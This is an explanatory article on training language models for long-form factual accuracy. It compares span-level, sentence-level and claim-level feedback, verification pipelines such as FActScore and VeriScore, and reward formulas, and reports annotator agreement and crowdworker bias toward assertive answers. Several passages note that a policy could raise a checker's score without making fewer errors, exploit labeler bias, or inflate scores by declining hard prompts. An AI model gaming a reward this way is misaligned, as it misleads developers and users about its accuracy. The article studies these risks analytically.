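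The sentence verdict is stricter about errors and doesn't depend on length. A sentence is desirable only if the verifier finds every claim in it supported, so one wrong claim makes the whole sentence undesirable. The Warsaw sentence would count as desirable despite its filler. Huang and Chen add the two losses, giving the sentence loss twice the weight.

They tested the sentence loss on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, by running one round of training with it and one without. F1@100 rose in both cases, from 0.617 to 0.771 with the sentence loss and to 0.731 without it. Precision rose only with the sentence loss, from 0.774 to 0.784, and fell to 0.733 without it. Training on whole answers alone seems to have made the model's answers longer but less accurate, and the sentence loss prevented the drop in accuracy.

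But the two losses also use different criteria. The sentence loss depends only on precision, while the whole-answer loss also rewards length, so a whole-answer label based on precision might have protected accuracy too. Huang and Chen also report that the sentence loss sometimes made training unstable, possibly because only a small part of their data had factuality labels. After three rounds, the full method had doubled the claims per answer from 67 to 135 but raised precision only to 0.796. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a gain with the released model but not when they retrained it.

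### Turning marks into edits

Developers can also use marked passages to produce better answers and train on those. Sky CH-Wang and three co-authors do this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, with demanding requests about each, such as designing a staff training programme based on a review. Annotators highlighted the parts of each answer they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

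Given the annotator's reasons, the same Llama model then rewrote the answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next form a training pair, with the later version preferred. For the longer Curie answer, the first edit might change "medicine" to "chemistry" and the second might cut the Warsaw sentence, giving two pairs.

Such pairs locate the error without a mask. The words before an edit are identical in both answers, so their contributions to DPO's loss cancel, and training acts on the edited words and whatever follows them. But DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. The risk is greater when the answers are nearly the same. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could fail catastrophically on their step-by-step pairs. For each kind of pair, they tried four losses and kept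 the one that did best on validation data. For all the edited pairs, that was a DPO variant called APO-down.

Four human judges then compared the trained models on 40 new requests. The researchers turned 263 of their choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Training pairs | Human Elo |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 |
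| Two sampled answers, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The step-by-step model's lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences implies that it would win about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the human data only just rule out a tie. In 2,898 comparisons by an automatic judge, the lead was clearer, at 207 to 291 points.

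Full rewrites did almost as well. They rated 22 points lower, which implies that the step-by-step model would win about 53% of the time, and the difference is not statistically significant. Both kinds of pair use the same marked spans, but a full rewrite changes several passages at once, so it doesn't isolate each correction. The step-by-step method also produced more pairs, 1,303 against 277. When the researchers cut its pairs to 277, its rating was still 1620. Having a much better answer to learn from seems to matter most, and isolating each correction adds little, if anything.

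The experiment can't show that Llama needed the spans, because it didn't test revisions based on general comments or no comments. The ratings don't measure factuality either, because judges chose the better answer overall. "Factually wrong" was one of 19 reasons annotators could give for disliking a span, alongside wordiness, poor tone and lack of depth.

The rewriter had help that the trained model wouldn't have, much as Llama did when Gu and colleagues showed it a reference document, but here the help did no harm. One difference is that the trained model still had the source document in its prompt when the judges tested it, so it could look up any facts the rewrites had taught it to include.

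### Larger models and newer algorithms

T5-large and GPT-2 large, the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments, each have fewer than a billion parameters. The later tests of Mask-DPO and of span-based rewriting used models with eight billion, and *FactAlign*'s ablation used one with two billion. Marking errors might help a larger model less, because it can already detect more of them, or more, if its errors are rarer and harder to find in a long answer. CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would improve frontier models.

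The algorithms have also changed. GRPO has no value model to trace a bad score back to a particular word, and its simpler form gives every token in an answer the same signal, so where rewards are placed could matter more than it did under PPO. Researchers have begun to build methods on this idea. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences, has a language model check whether the evidence supports each one, and combines those scores with a reward for the correct final answer. It addresses questions that take several steps to answer, not long-form answers as such. *BALTO* (2026) proposes token-level training against false statements and describes token-level rewards for this purpose as underexplored.

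*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) shows how to use sentence rewards in a method that compares answers in a group. The method scores each sentence against a text corpus and adds that score to two rewards for the whole response. It then gives every token the total for its sentence and compares that total with the group's average.

In the earlier example, four answers scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and plain GRPO gave the middle two a weight of zero, so the policy learned nothing from them. If one of those two consists of two equally long sentences, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.5, sentence rewards give the good sentence a weight of about 1.4 and the bad one about −1.4, so the answer contributes to training.

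Setting the weight on the corpus reward to zero gives all the tokens in an answer the same signal again, but it also removes the corpus evidence. Comparing the method with and without that reward would therefore not isolate the effect of marking where the errors are. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to keep the evidence and give every token the average of its answer's sentence scores.

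## The case for splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

A sentence can be partly true. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 factual statements per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones. Sentence labels like those in Mask-DPO give a mixed sentence a single pass or fail. Splitting the sentence into claims lets a checker count the true and false parts separately.

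Short claims also make better search queries than whole paragraphs. A language model can compare a claim such as "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in medicine" with the search results, so developers can score thousands of answers without asking a person to read them. Because the labels concern only facts, fluent writing should influence them much less than it influences a judge who picks between whole answers.

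### From an answer to a score

Checkers differ in the details, but most follow the same five steps.

1. A language model extracts the claims, often one sentence at a time.
2. It words each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. "Her 1911 prize was in medicine" becomes "Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in medicine".
3. A search program retrieves passages that might confirm or refute the claim.
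4. A verifier reads the claim alongside the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
5. A formula combines the labels into one number for the answer.

The first two steps have competing goals, because a claim should copy the answer faithfully but also make sense alone. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses an extraction prompt with instructions to replace pronouns with names, add nothing that the paragraph doesn't state, and leave false statements as they are. Without the last instruction, the model might correct "medicine" to "chemistry" in a claim about Curie, and the error would not reach the verifier.

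Strict copying fails when an answer relies on the question. If someone asks who discovered polonium, the reply "Marie Curie" contains no complete claim. *TriQua* (2026) lets the model use the question and context to form a fact, but only when the text is too short to state one by itself.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the original FActScore software works. The software cuts the answer into sentences and, for each one, finds similar sentences that people have already split into claims, which it shows to the language model as examples. For each resulting claim, it searches Wikipedia using the topic and the claim, puts the five most relevant passages in front of the claim, and asks the verifier "True or False?" The score is the share of claims that the verifier labels true.

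### FActScore and its three assumptions

The FActScore of an answer is the share of its claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so it can raise its score by declining difficult prompts. ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT less than 1%, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

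The definition depends on three assumptions:

- nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim;
- every claim matters equally;
- passages in the source don't contradict or overlap with one another.

The researchers chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. Biographies are mostly specific and objective, and Wikipedia is mostly consistent with itself. But no task makes the second assumption true, because some facts matter more than others even in a biography, so weighting them equally is a decision about how to count.

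Automatic checking was still new in 2023, so the researchers first had people check the claims. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, for biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and a second group labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled each claim, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

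The researchers also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were absent from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true, and five were matters of opinion. Three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved a point on which Wikipedia was inconsistent. So even with careful human labels, fewer than half of the unsupported claims were outright contradicted.

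For each system, at least one version of the automatic checker came within two points of the human score. These scores are averages, so mistakes on single claims can cancel out. No version was best for all three systems. The one that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

Automation also changed what the score measured. Judging from the published percentages, annotators seem to have counted an irrelevant claim against a biography just as they did an unsupported one. Under that rule, the longer Curie answer would score 4/7, or 0.57, if annotators called both Warsaw claims irrelevant. The automatic checker gives it 6/7 because it checks only whether each claim is true. Later checkers have the same weakness. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from answers scored with a newer checker, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered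 at length.

The absolute scores also depend on which models do the checking. Lage and Ostermann replaced the commercial models with open ones and rescored biographies written by ten language models. The order of the ten stayed the same and the correlation with the original scores was above 0.99, but GPT-4 scored 50.1%, against 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original set-ups. A uniform drop would not change how a developer ranks answers, but it would change which answers pass a fixed cut-off, such as *FactAlign*'s threshold of 0.75 for a desirable answer. Training also requires ranking two answers to the same question, which is much harder than ranking models by their averages over hundreds of biographies.

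### Searching the web and leaving out opinions

Most questions don't have a Wikipedia article that covers everything a good answer might say. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search results instead. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) write in *VERISCORE* that SAFE reuses FActScore's examples for extracting claims and adds two steps, in which a language model rewrites vague references and then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. They object that these steps are slow and that the second also discards claims worth verifying.

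Their own checker, VeriScore, is meant to extract the right claims the first time. It looks for verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. It ignores advice, opinion and fiction. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, adds that a reliable outside source should be able to confirm the claim. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" counts as one claim, although FActScore's approach might split it into three.

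VeriScore gives the extractor each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. For question answering, it also includes the question. When Song and colleagues ran the extractor on GPT-4's answers, it found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 in short stories, so it seems to tell the two kinds of writing apart.

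Three judges compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts. In 360 judgements, they preferred SAFE's list only 26 times. They complained that SAFE extracted trivial claims ("3.2 is a number") and overlapping ones. It split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, one mistake would count as three errors. But Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, and asked the judges to favour the list with the least unverifiable content. The full version of SAFE might have removed some of the claims the judges disliked.

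VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and gives the verifier the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Annotators who labelled 320 claims this way found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Conflicting results, which would violate FActScore's third assumption, made only 2% of the claims inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" label.

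Such labels penalise claims that are hard to look up. One answer included the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the verifier marked the claim unsupported. Other claims failed because they summarised a person's career or a country's economy, and no single snippet would confirm them. A policy trained on these labels receives a lower reward for a true but poorly documented statement than for a well-known one.

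Researchers still use VeriScore with newer models doing the work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### What each formula rewards

Suppose two answers to the same question have gone through the first four steps. Answer A makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported. Answer B makes 25, of which 20 are supported. Which answer is better depends on the formula. Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total.

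| Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, S/T | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | B |
| 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| S − 0.6T | 3 | 5 | B |
| S − 0.8T | 1 | 0 | A |

Precision measures how much a reader can trust a claim picked at random. It doesn't reward detail, so a model that makes a single safe claim can score 1. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in biographies, although GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

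F1@K, which VeriScore takes from SAFE, adds recall to correct for this. Answer A has a recall of 9/20, or 0.45, and B has reached the target of 20 supported claims, so its recall is 1. As long as S is no greater than K, the harmonic mean simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

For answer A, this gives 18/30, or 0.60. With K set to 10, A would score 0.90 and beat B's 0.89, but with K set to 11, it would score 0.86 and lose. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models under test produced for each kind of prompt. This ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The same answer can therefore score lower because other models have started to make more claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises short, direct answers to questions that don't need long ones.

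The all-or-nothing rule comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It suits a reader who needs to rely on everything in the answer, but it becomes harsh as answers grow. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of getting the reward, and one with 25 claims has a 28% chance. An answer with one error also scores the same as an answer with twenty. With GRPO, if every answer in a group contains an error, they all score zero, and the policy gets no signal about which was closest to error-free.

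Wang and colleagues partly offset the pressure towards short answers by subtracting up to 0.2 for a lack of detail (and up to 0.2 more for garbled text). A flawless answer that contains only what the question requires therefore scores 0.8, and a flawless detailed one scores 1. If the short version is certain to be correct, the detailed one scores higher on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being entirely correct. With 15 added claims, each would need about a 98.5% chance of being correct. Their models did make fewer claims per answer after training.

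The formula in the last two rows of the table charges a fixed cost, ε (epsilon), for every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use it as the factuality reward for a model that lists its claims with a confidence for each before writing the final answer. With *z* equal to 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

reward = Σ (z − ε) = S − εT

Without the penalty ε on each claim, a model could raise its score simply by making more claims, since false ones would not lower it. Answer A scores 9 − 10ε and answer B scores 20 − 25ε, so they tie when ε is 11/15, or about 0.73. B wins below that value and A wins above it. B has 15 more claims than A and 11 more supported ones, so the threshold is the fraction of the additional claims that are supported.

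Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6, which gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall in their experiments, while a value of 1 made the model too cautious. They require the claims to be relevant, verifiable and faithful to the model's reasoning, and give a flat −1 to an answer that fails any of these requirements. An answer that meets them all but has only 4 supported claims out of 10 earns 4 − 6 = −2, which is lower than the score for failing a requirement.

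A developer can also reward detail directly. Apart from a term for relevance, the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S), as Amatya and colleagues write it. When λ is zero, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.77. With natural logarithms, B overtakes A once λ exceeds about 0.07.

All of these formulas determine how much an error counts against an answer, although only ε makes the amount explicit. Suppose a model has written answer A and is considering one more claim. Adding it raises the expected score only if the model's estimate of the chance that the claim is supported exceeds 90% under precision, 60% under Liu and Wang's reward, or 30% under F1@20. F1@20 becomes much stricter after an answer reaches 20 supported claims. For answer B, the next claim needs about an 80% chance of being supported.

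A developer can't determine the right threshold by checking claims. Someone collecting leads to verify later may want B, which has 11 more facts and 4 more errors than A. Someone reading about a drug they are about to take would probably want A, and might reasonably want neither. Choosing the formula means deciding how many errors a reader should accept in return for more detail, so a claim-based reward contains a value judgement even when every label is correct.

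### Turning claim scores into preference pairs

The same judgement applies to offline training, where developers use the scores to decide which answer in a pair to prefer. FactTune, an early version of this by Tian and colleagues, builds DPO pairs by matching each answer to a question with every other answer and preferring the one with the higher average claim score. With *m* questions, *n* answers to each and *k* ties, this gives m × n(n − 1)/2 − k pairs. The researchers used ten biographies of each of 296 people, for up to 13,320 pairs. For medical questions, they used six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 conditions, for up to 13,500 pairs. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims. In one version, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia. The other version used the model's own confidence as the score.

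The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on people and conditions that weren't in the training data. Llama 2 Chat is the version of the model that Meta itself trained on human preferences.

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Precision | Medical answers: correct / incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
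| FactTune, confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |

Although precision doesn't reward detail, the Wikipedia version made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones after training. The confidence version mostly made fewer errors. Both had better precision than Llama 2 Chat, but that is weak evidence against training on human preferences as such, because Meta trained Llama 2 Chat for general conversation, while FactTune was trained on the two tasks in the test. The two methods can also be combined. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia version to Llama 2 Chat, incorrect claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and correct ones rose slightly.

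These results measure FactTune with FActScore, the same checker used to train it, so the model might have learned to raise its score without making fewer errors. To test this, the researchers had people count the errors in answers from a version based on the first Llama model. Most of the improvement was real. In biographies, the human estimate of precision rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as FActScore's. In medical answers, it rose by 18 points, while FActScore overstated the gain at 27.

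Tian and colleagues also tested whether splitting answers into claims helped. In the confidence version, they scored only names and similar phrases instead of complete claims. Precision in biographies was 69% with names and 81% to 84% with claims. For medical answers, the difference was between zero and five points. The two approaches also measured confidence differently, since the first resampled each name in place and the second asked a question about each claim. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of unit affects the results.

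Gu and colleagues filter out some uninformative pairs, such as those where the preferred answer contains nothing correct, but the choice of formula matters more than the filter. FactTune would rank answer A above answer B because A has higher precision. Ranking them by F1@20 would put B first, and DPO would then train the model in the opposite direction, even though the claims, evidence and labels are the same.

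### True claims that make a false answer

Scoring an answer by adding up its true claims works only if an answer made of true claims is itself true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show that this can fail. They asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man from American football. The model described one person, born in 1936 and dead by 1970. The birth date was the swimmer's and the date of death was the football man's. No such person existed, but the biography's FActScore was 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim about one Dick Hanley or the other.

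Their fix, D-FActScore, checks claims in groups. A language model first sorts the claims by the person each seems to describe to a reader who knows only the text. The checker then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. The Hanley claims form one group, so some of them fail whichever page the checker picks.

People applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models.

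| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Grouping the claims put Tulu ahead of Llama. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences accurately from the pages it received, which helped its FActScore, but was worse at telling namesakes apart. They deliberately chose ambiguous names and gave the models search results that could cover several people, so the gaps don't measure how often models merge namesakes in ordinary use. The automatic version of D-FActScore found a gap of only 8.9 points for Llama, about half the 16.4 points that people found. It also needs a source that keeps namesakes apart, as Wikipedia does by giving each person a page. Web search results can't fill that role because they mix namesakes together.

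Besides names, splitting can also lose the causal link between two facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and only the word "because" is wrong. Song and colleagues give a more realistic example, the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without testing whether one solidified the other.

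VeriScore leaves such claims whole, but long claims are harder to verify. Claims from answers to everyday "explain it to me" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from FActScore's biographies, and Song and colleagues expect the longer ones to be inconclusive more often. A developer therefore has to choose between short claims, which are easy to check but leave out the connections, and long ones, which keep the connections but may go unconfirmed even when true.

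Some later systems split the answer into claims and also record how those claims were connected. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, has a language model return the atomic claims, a logical formula that joins them, and a list of any causal links. If the original statement was "X happened and Y happened", the formula is true only when both parts are true. The system is designed for single complicated claims, and a long answer would contain many more connections to record.

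An answer can also get the order of events wrong. If it put Curie's chemistry prize before her physics prize, the claim about each prize would still pass its own check. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) proposes DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions that have no order. DoveScore checks both against a source text, then compares the order of the correct events in the answer with their order in the source and includes the agreement in the score. It can make this comparison only when the source makes the order clear.

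Checking an answer's claims also can't reveal what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that explained how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she got it back and became queen. Its precision was high, and F1@K wouldn't reliably catch the gap either, because it counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are. Ten facts about Mary's childhood could bring the count up to K. A better test compares the answer with a list of claims a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang measure recall this way with FactRBench, a benchmark that supplies such lists, but someone has to write a list for every question.

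The assumption that every claim matters equally is harder to fix. In the earlier paracetamol example, the answer with a tenfold overdose and the answer with the wrong year for the drug's first sale both scored 0.90. VeriScore leaves out some trivial claims when it extracts them, but gives the rest equal weight. An all-or-nothing rule is instead too harsh on minor errors, because it penalizes the wrong year as heavily as the overdose.

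A weighted score gives each claim a weight *w* and equals Σwz / Σw. If the dose has a weight of 11 and the other nine claims each have a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong dose scores 9/20, or 0.45, and the one with the wrong year scores 19/20, or 0.95. Choosing the weight of 11 is still difficult, because search results don't show how much the dose matters to the parent who asked.

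## Which judgement gives the cleaner signal about factuality

The formulas above take the labels as given, but two judges may label the same text differently, or agree and both be wrong. Their mistakes may also be biased, for example if they miss more errors in confident answers than in hesitant ones. A clean signal would need judges who agree, labels that match the facts, and mistakes without bias. Bias does the most harm in training, because a policy can learn to exploit it.

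### How often judges agree

Wu and colleagues had two workers mark errors in the same 300 answers. The workers rarely marked exactly the same boundaries for an error, but they agreed on whether there was a factual error in 92% of sentences. They also agreed on irrelevance for 83% of sub-sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, four annotators judged the same 100 items. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was 0.47, measured by Fleiss's kappa. Their agreement on which exact spans to mark, and why, was negligible.

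The 92% looks far better than 0.47, but it is a raw percentage, and kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two workers who each flagged 5% of sentences at random would agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because neither flagged anything, and their kappa would be zero. So 92% agreement could be far better than chance or barely better, depending on how common errors are.

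The data for Wu and colleagues' factuality reward model contained 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without. If each worker flagged a third of all sentences, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa would be about 0.82. The share they actually flagged was probably lower, because those counts leave out sentences that workers marked only for irrelevance. If it was 10%, kappa would be about 0.56. For a choice between two equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agree about 74% of the time.

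Three other studies measured agreement among people. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked subject experts to choose between answers. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers look for errors in whole outputs, and Amatya and colleagues had two of their own researchers judge whether search results supported single claims. In the table, a tilde marks an estimate that assumes both judges use each label equally often.

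| Judgement | Study | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better | CH-Wang and colleagues | ~74% | 0.47 |
| Which answer is better | Sachdeva and colleagues | | 0.36 |
| Output contains a factual error | Hosking and colleagues | | 0.64 |
| Sentence contains a factual error | Wu and colleagues | 92% | ~0.56 to 0.82 |
| Search results support a claim | Amatya and colleagues | 78% | 0.50 |

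The studies corrected agreement for chance in different ways, which can give different values for the same data. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa when a label is rare, as factual errors were in their data.

Judges seem to agree more about errors than about which answer is better, but the gap is much smaller than the figures of 92% and 0.47 suggest. The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers from about 70 who took a qualifying test, and gave them the relevant passages and a human-written answer. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators compared the overall quality of long answers to deliberately difficult requests.

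A fairer comparison would keep the people and the questions the same. Wu and colleagues come closest, since the same group of workers marked errors and chose between whole answers. They found that workers agreed more on each kind of error than on preferences, and they attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the errors. But workers could also call a pair of answers a tie, so they had three options instead of two. If the comparison used raw percentages, the extra option would account for some of the difference.

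Splitting answers into claims doesn't guarantee agreement either. Amatya and colleagues' two judges assessed one claim at a time, with its search results, and their kappa was only 0.50. The sample deliberately included as many rejected claims as accepted ones, so it probably contained more difficult cases than a typical answer.

Experts didn't always prefer the same answer. Sachdeva and colleagues' agreement figure of 0.36 is an average over seven fields, which ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics, where the experts agreed no more often than they would by chance. Each field's figure is based on only about 15 questions, so the differences between fields may not mean much.

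CH-Wang and colleagues' negligible agreement on spans is weaker evidence against marking errors than it seems, because they asked annotators to highlight what they liked or disliked without requiring them to find everything. Suppose an answer has ten equally noticeable faults and two annotators each mark five at random. On average, they will mark only 2.5 of the same faults, even if both would accept all ten when asked.

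Wu and colleagues told their workers to identify every error, so an unmarked sentence in their data counts as correct. When annotators highlight only what they choose, an unmarked sentence may contain an error they didn't bother to mark. Their highlights can still guide a rewrite, but a developer who treated the unmarked text as correct would train an error detector on false labels.

### How well reward models predict the labels

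If a judgement depends on something visible in the text, a reward model should be able to learn to predict it. Wu and colleagues' preference model picked the workers' preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, while their factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

Those two scores have different baselines. Guessing gets 50% on pairs, while a model that called every sentence correct would get about 68% if the test sentences had errors as often as the training sentences did. So the preference model beat its baseline by about 7 points and the factuality model by about 10. The relevance model scored 69.6%, lower than the factuality model, but its baseline was also lower because about half of its training examples had errors, so it beat that baseline by around 17 points.

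The factuality model's F1 score on errors, the harmonic mean of the share of errors it caught and the share of its flags that were right, was 67.5. Together with the accuracy and the same assumed error rate, this score implies that the model caught about 72% of the false sentences and that more than a third of its flags were wrong.

The completeness model is a better comparison for the preference model, because both chose between pairs and were trained with the same loss. It was right 70.9% of the time with 6,821 training pairs, fewer than half of the preference model's 14,981. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that judging one property is less ambiguous than judging everything at once. But a formula produced the completeness labels, and a formula is more consistent than a person. The experiment also included no preferences based on factuality alone, so we don't know how predictable those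 would have been.

Disagreement between judges probably doesn't explain all of the preference model's errors. If the workers agreed 74% of the time, as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did, and each chose the more popular answer at the same rate, a perfect predictor could match about 84% of their choices. The preference model fell well short of that, possibly because it was too small to detect what the workers noticed.

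The factuality model's mistakes were partly systematic. Wu and colleagues read 20 sentences that it had misjudged and found that it often failed on highly abstractive sentences, as opposed to ones copied from the passages. A policy trained on its scores could score higher by copying, even where its own wording would have been just as accurate.

### Crowdworkers miss errors in confident answers

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected error marks and overall scores from separate groups of crowdworkers. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models, along with human-written versions.

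The researchers then used Lasso, a regression method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to predict the overall score from the error marks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller weights, so a developer who trained on such scores would penalise refusals more heavily than false statements.

The weights measure only how much the errors that crowdworkers noticed lower a text's score. If both groups missed the same false statement, the regression would treat the text as accurate and its high score as deserved.

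Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated these texts lower overall more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They also marked more factual errors in these texts, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers formed a general impression of each text first and then found errors to match it.

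Their second experiment, which compared cautious and assertive answers, also included answers in simple language, in complex language and with no style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 answers, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals because the cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% to 24%.

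| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to treat assertive answers as more accurate.

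The researchers' percentages are based on about 60 answers per style, so the true difference between cautious and assertive answers could be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't neutral judges. But crowdworkers would have to be missing a lot of errors for the gap in the assertive row to be so large.

The crowdworkers' agreement score of 0.64 for factuality in the first experiment did not reveal this problem, because people who overlook the same errors agree with one another.

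Lack of evidence probably explains part of it. Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had to search for evidence themselves, for £0.60 per pair of answers. Wu and colleagues gave their workers the relevant passages, which should have made confident falsehoods easier to catch, but nobody tested this by varying the tone of those answers.

Evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with repetition, which a reader can spot without looking anything up. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers written without a style instruction, crowdworkers found it in 3.2% and the researchers in 5.1%.

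Marking errors does not by itself remove the style bias in overall judgements. The overall scores may have had a similar problem, since perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. But better answers might also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias.

Looking for specific errors first changed how workers judged the whole text. Their overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the scores of workers who hadn't looked. A developer could therefore ask judges to mark errors before choosing between answers, as WebGPT's full procedure did, though their choices would still not account for errors they failed to mark.

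### What experts' preferences reflect

In Sachdeva and colleagues' dataset, HaluQuestQA, experts both marked errors in answers and chose the better answer to each question, so the two kinds of judgement can be compared on the same answers. The dataset has 698 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with the highest-voted human answer and one from GPT-4. Three experts in each of seven fields marked false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant text, missing information, and unhelpful examples or references.

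The experts preferred GPT-4's answer to the human one 81% of the time, from 67% in physics to 91% in history. Factual errors are unlikely to explain such a large lead, because both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored high on factuality. Both also scored high on relevance, but worse on completeness and references. The researchers scored factuality, relevance and completeness by the share of an answer's sentences without that kind of error.

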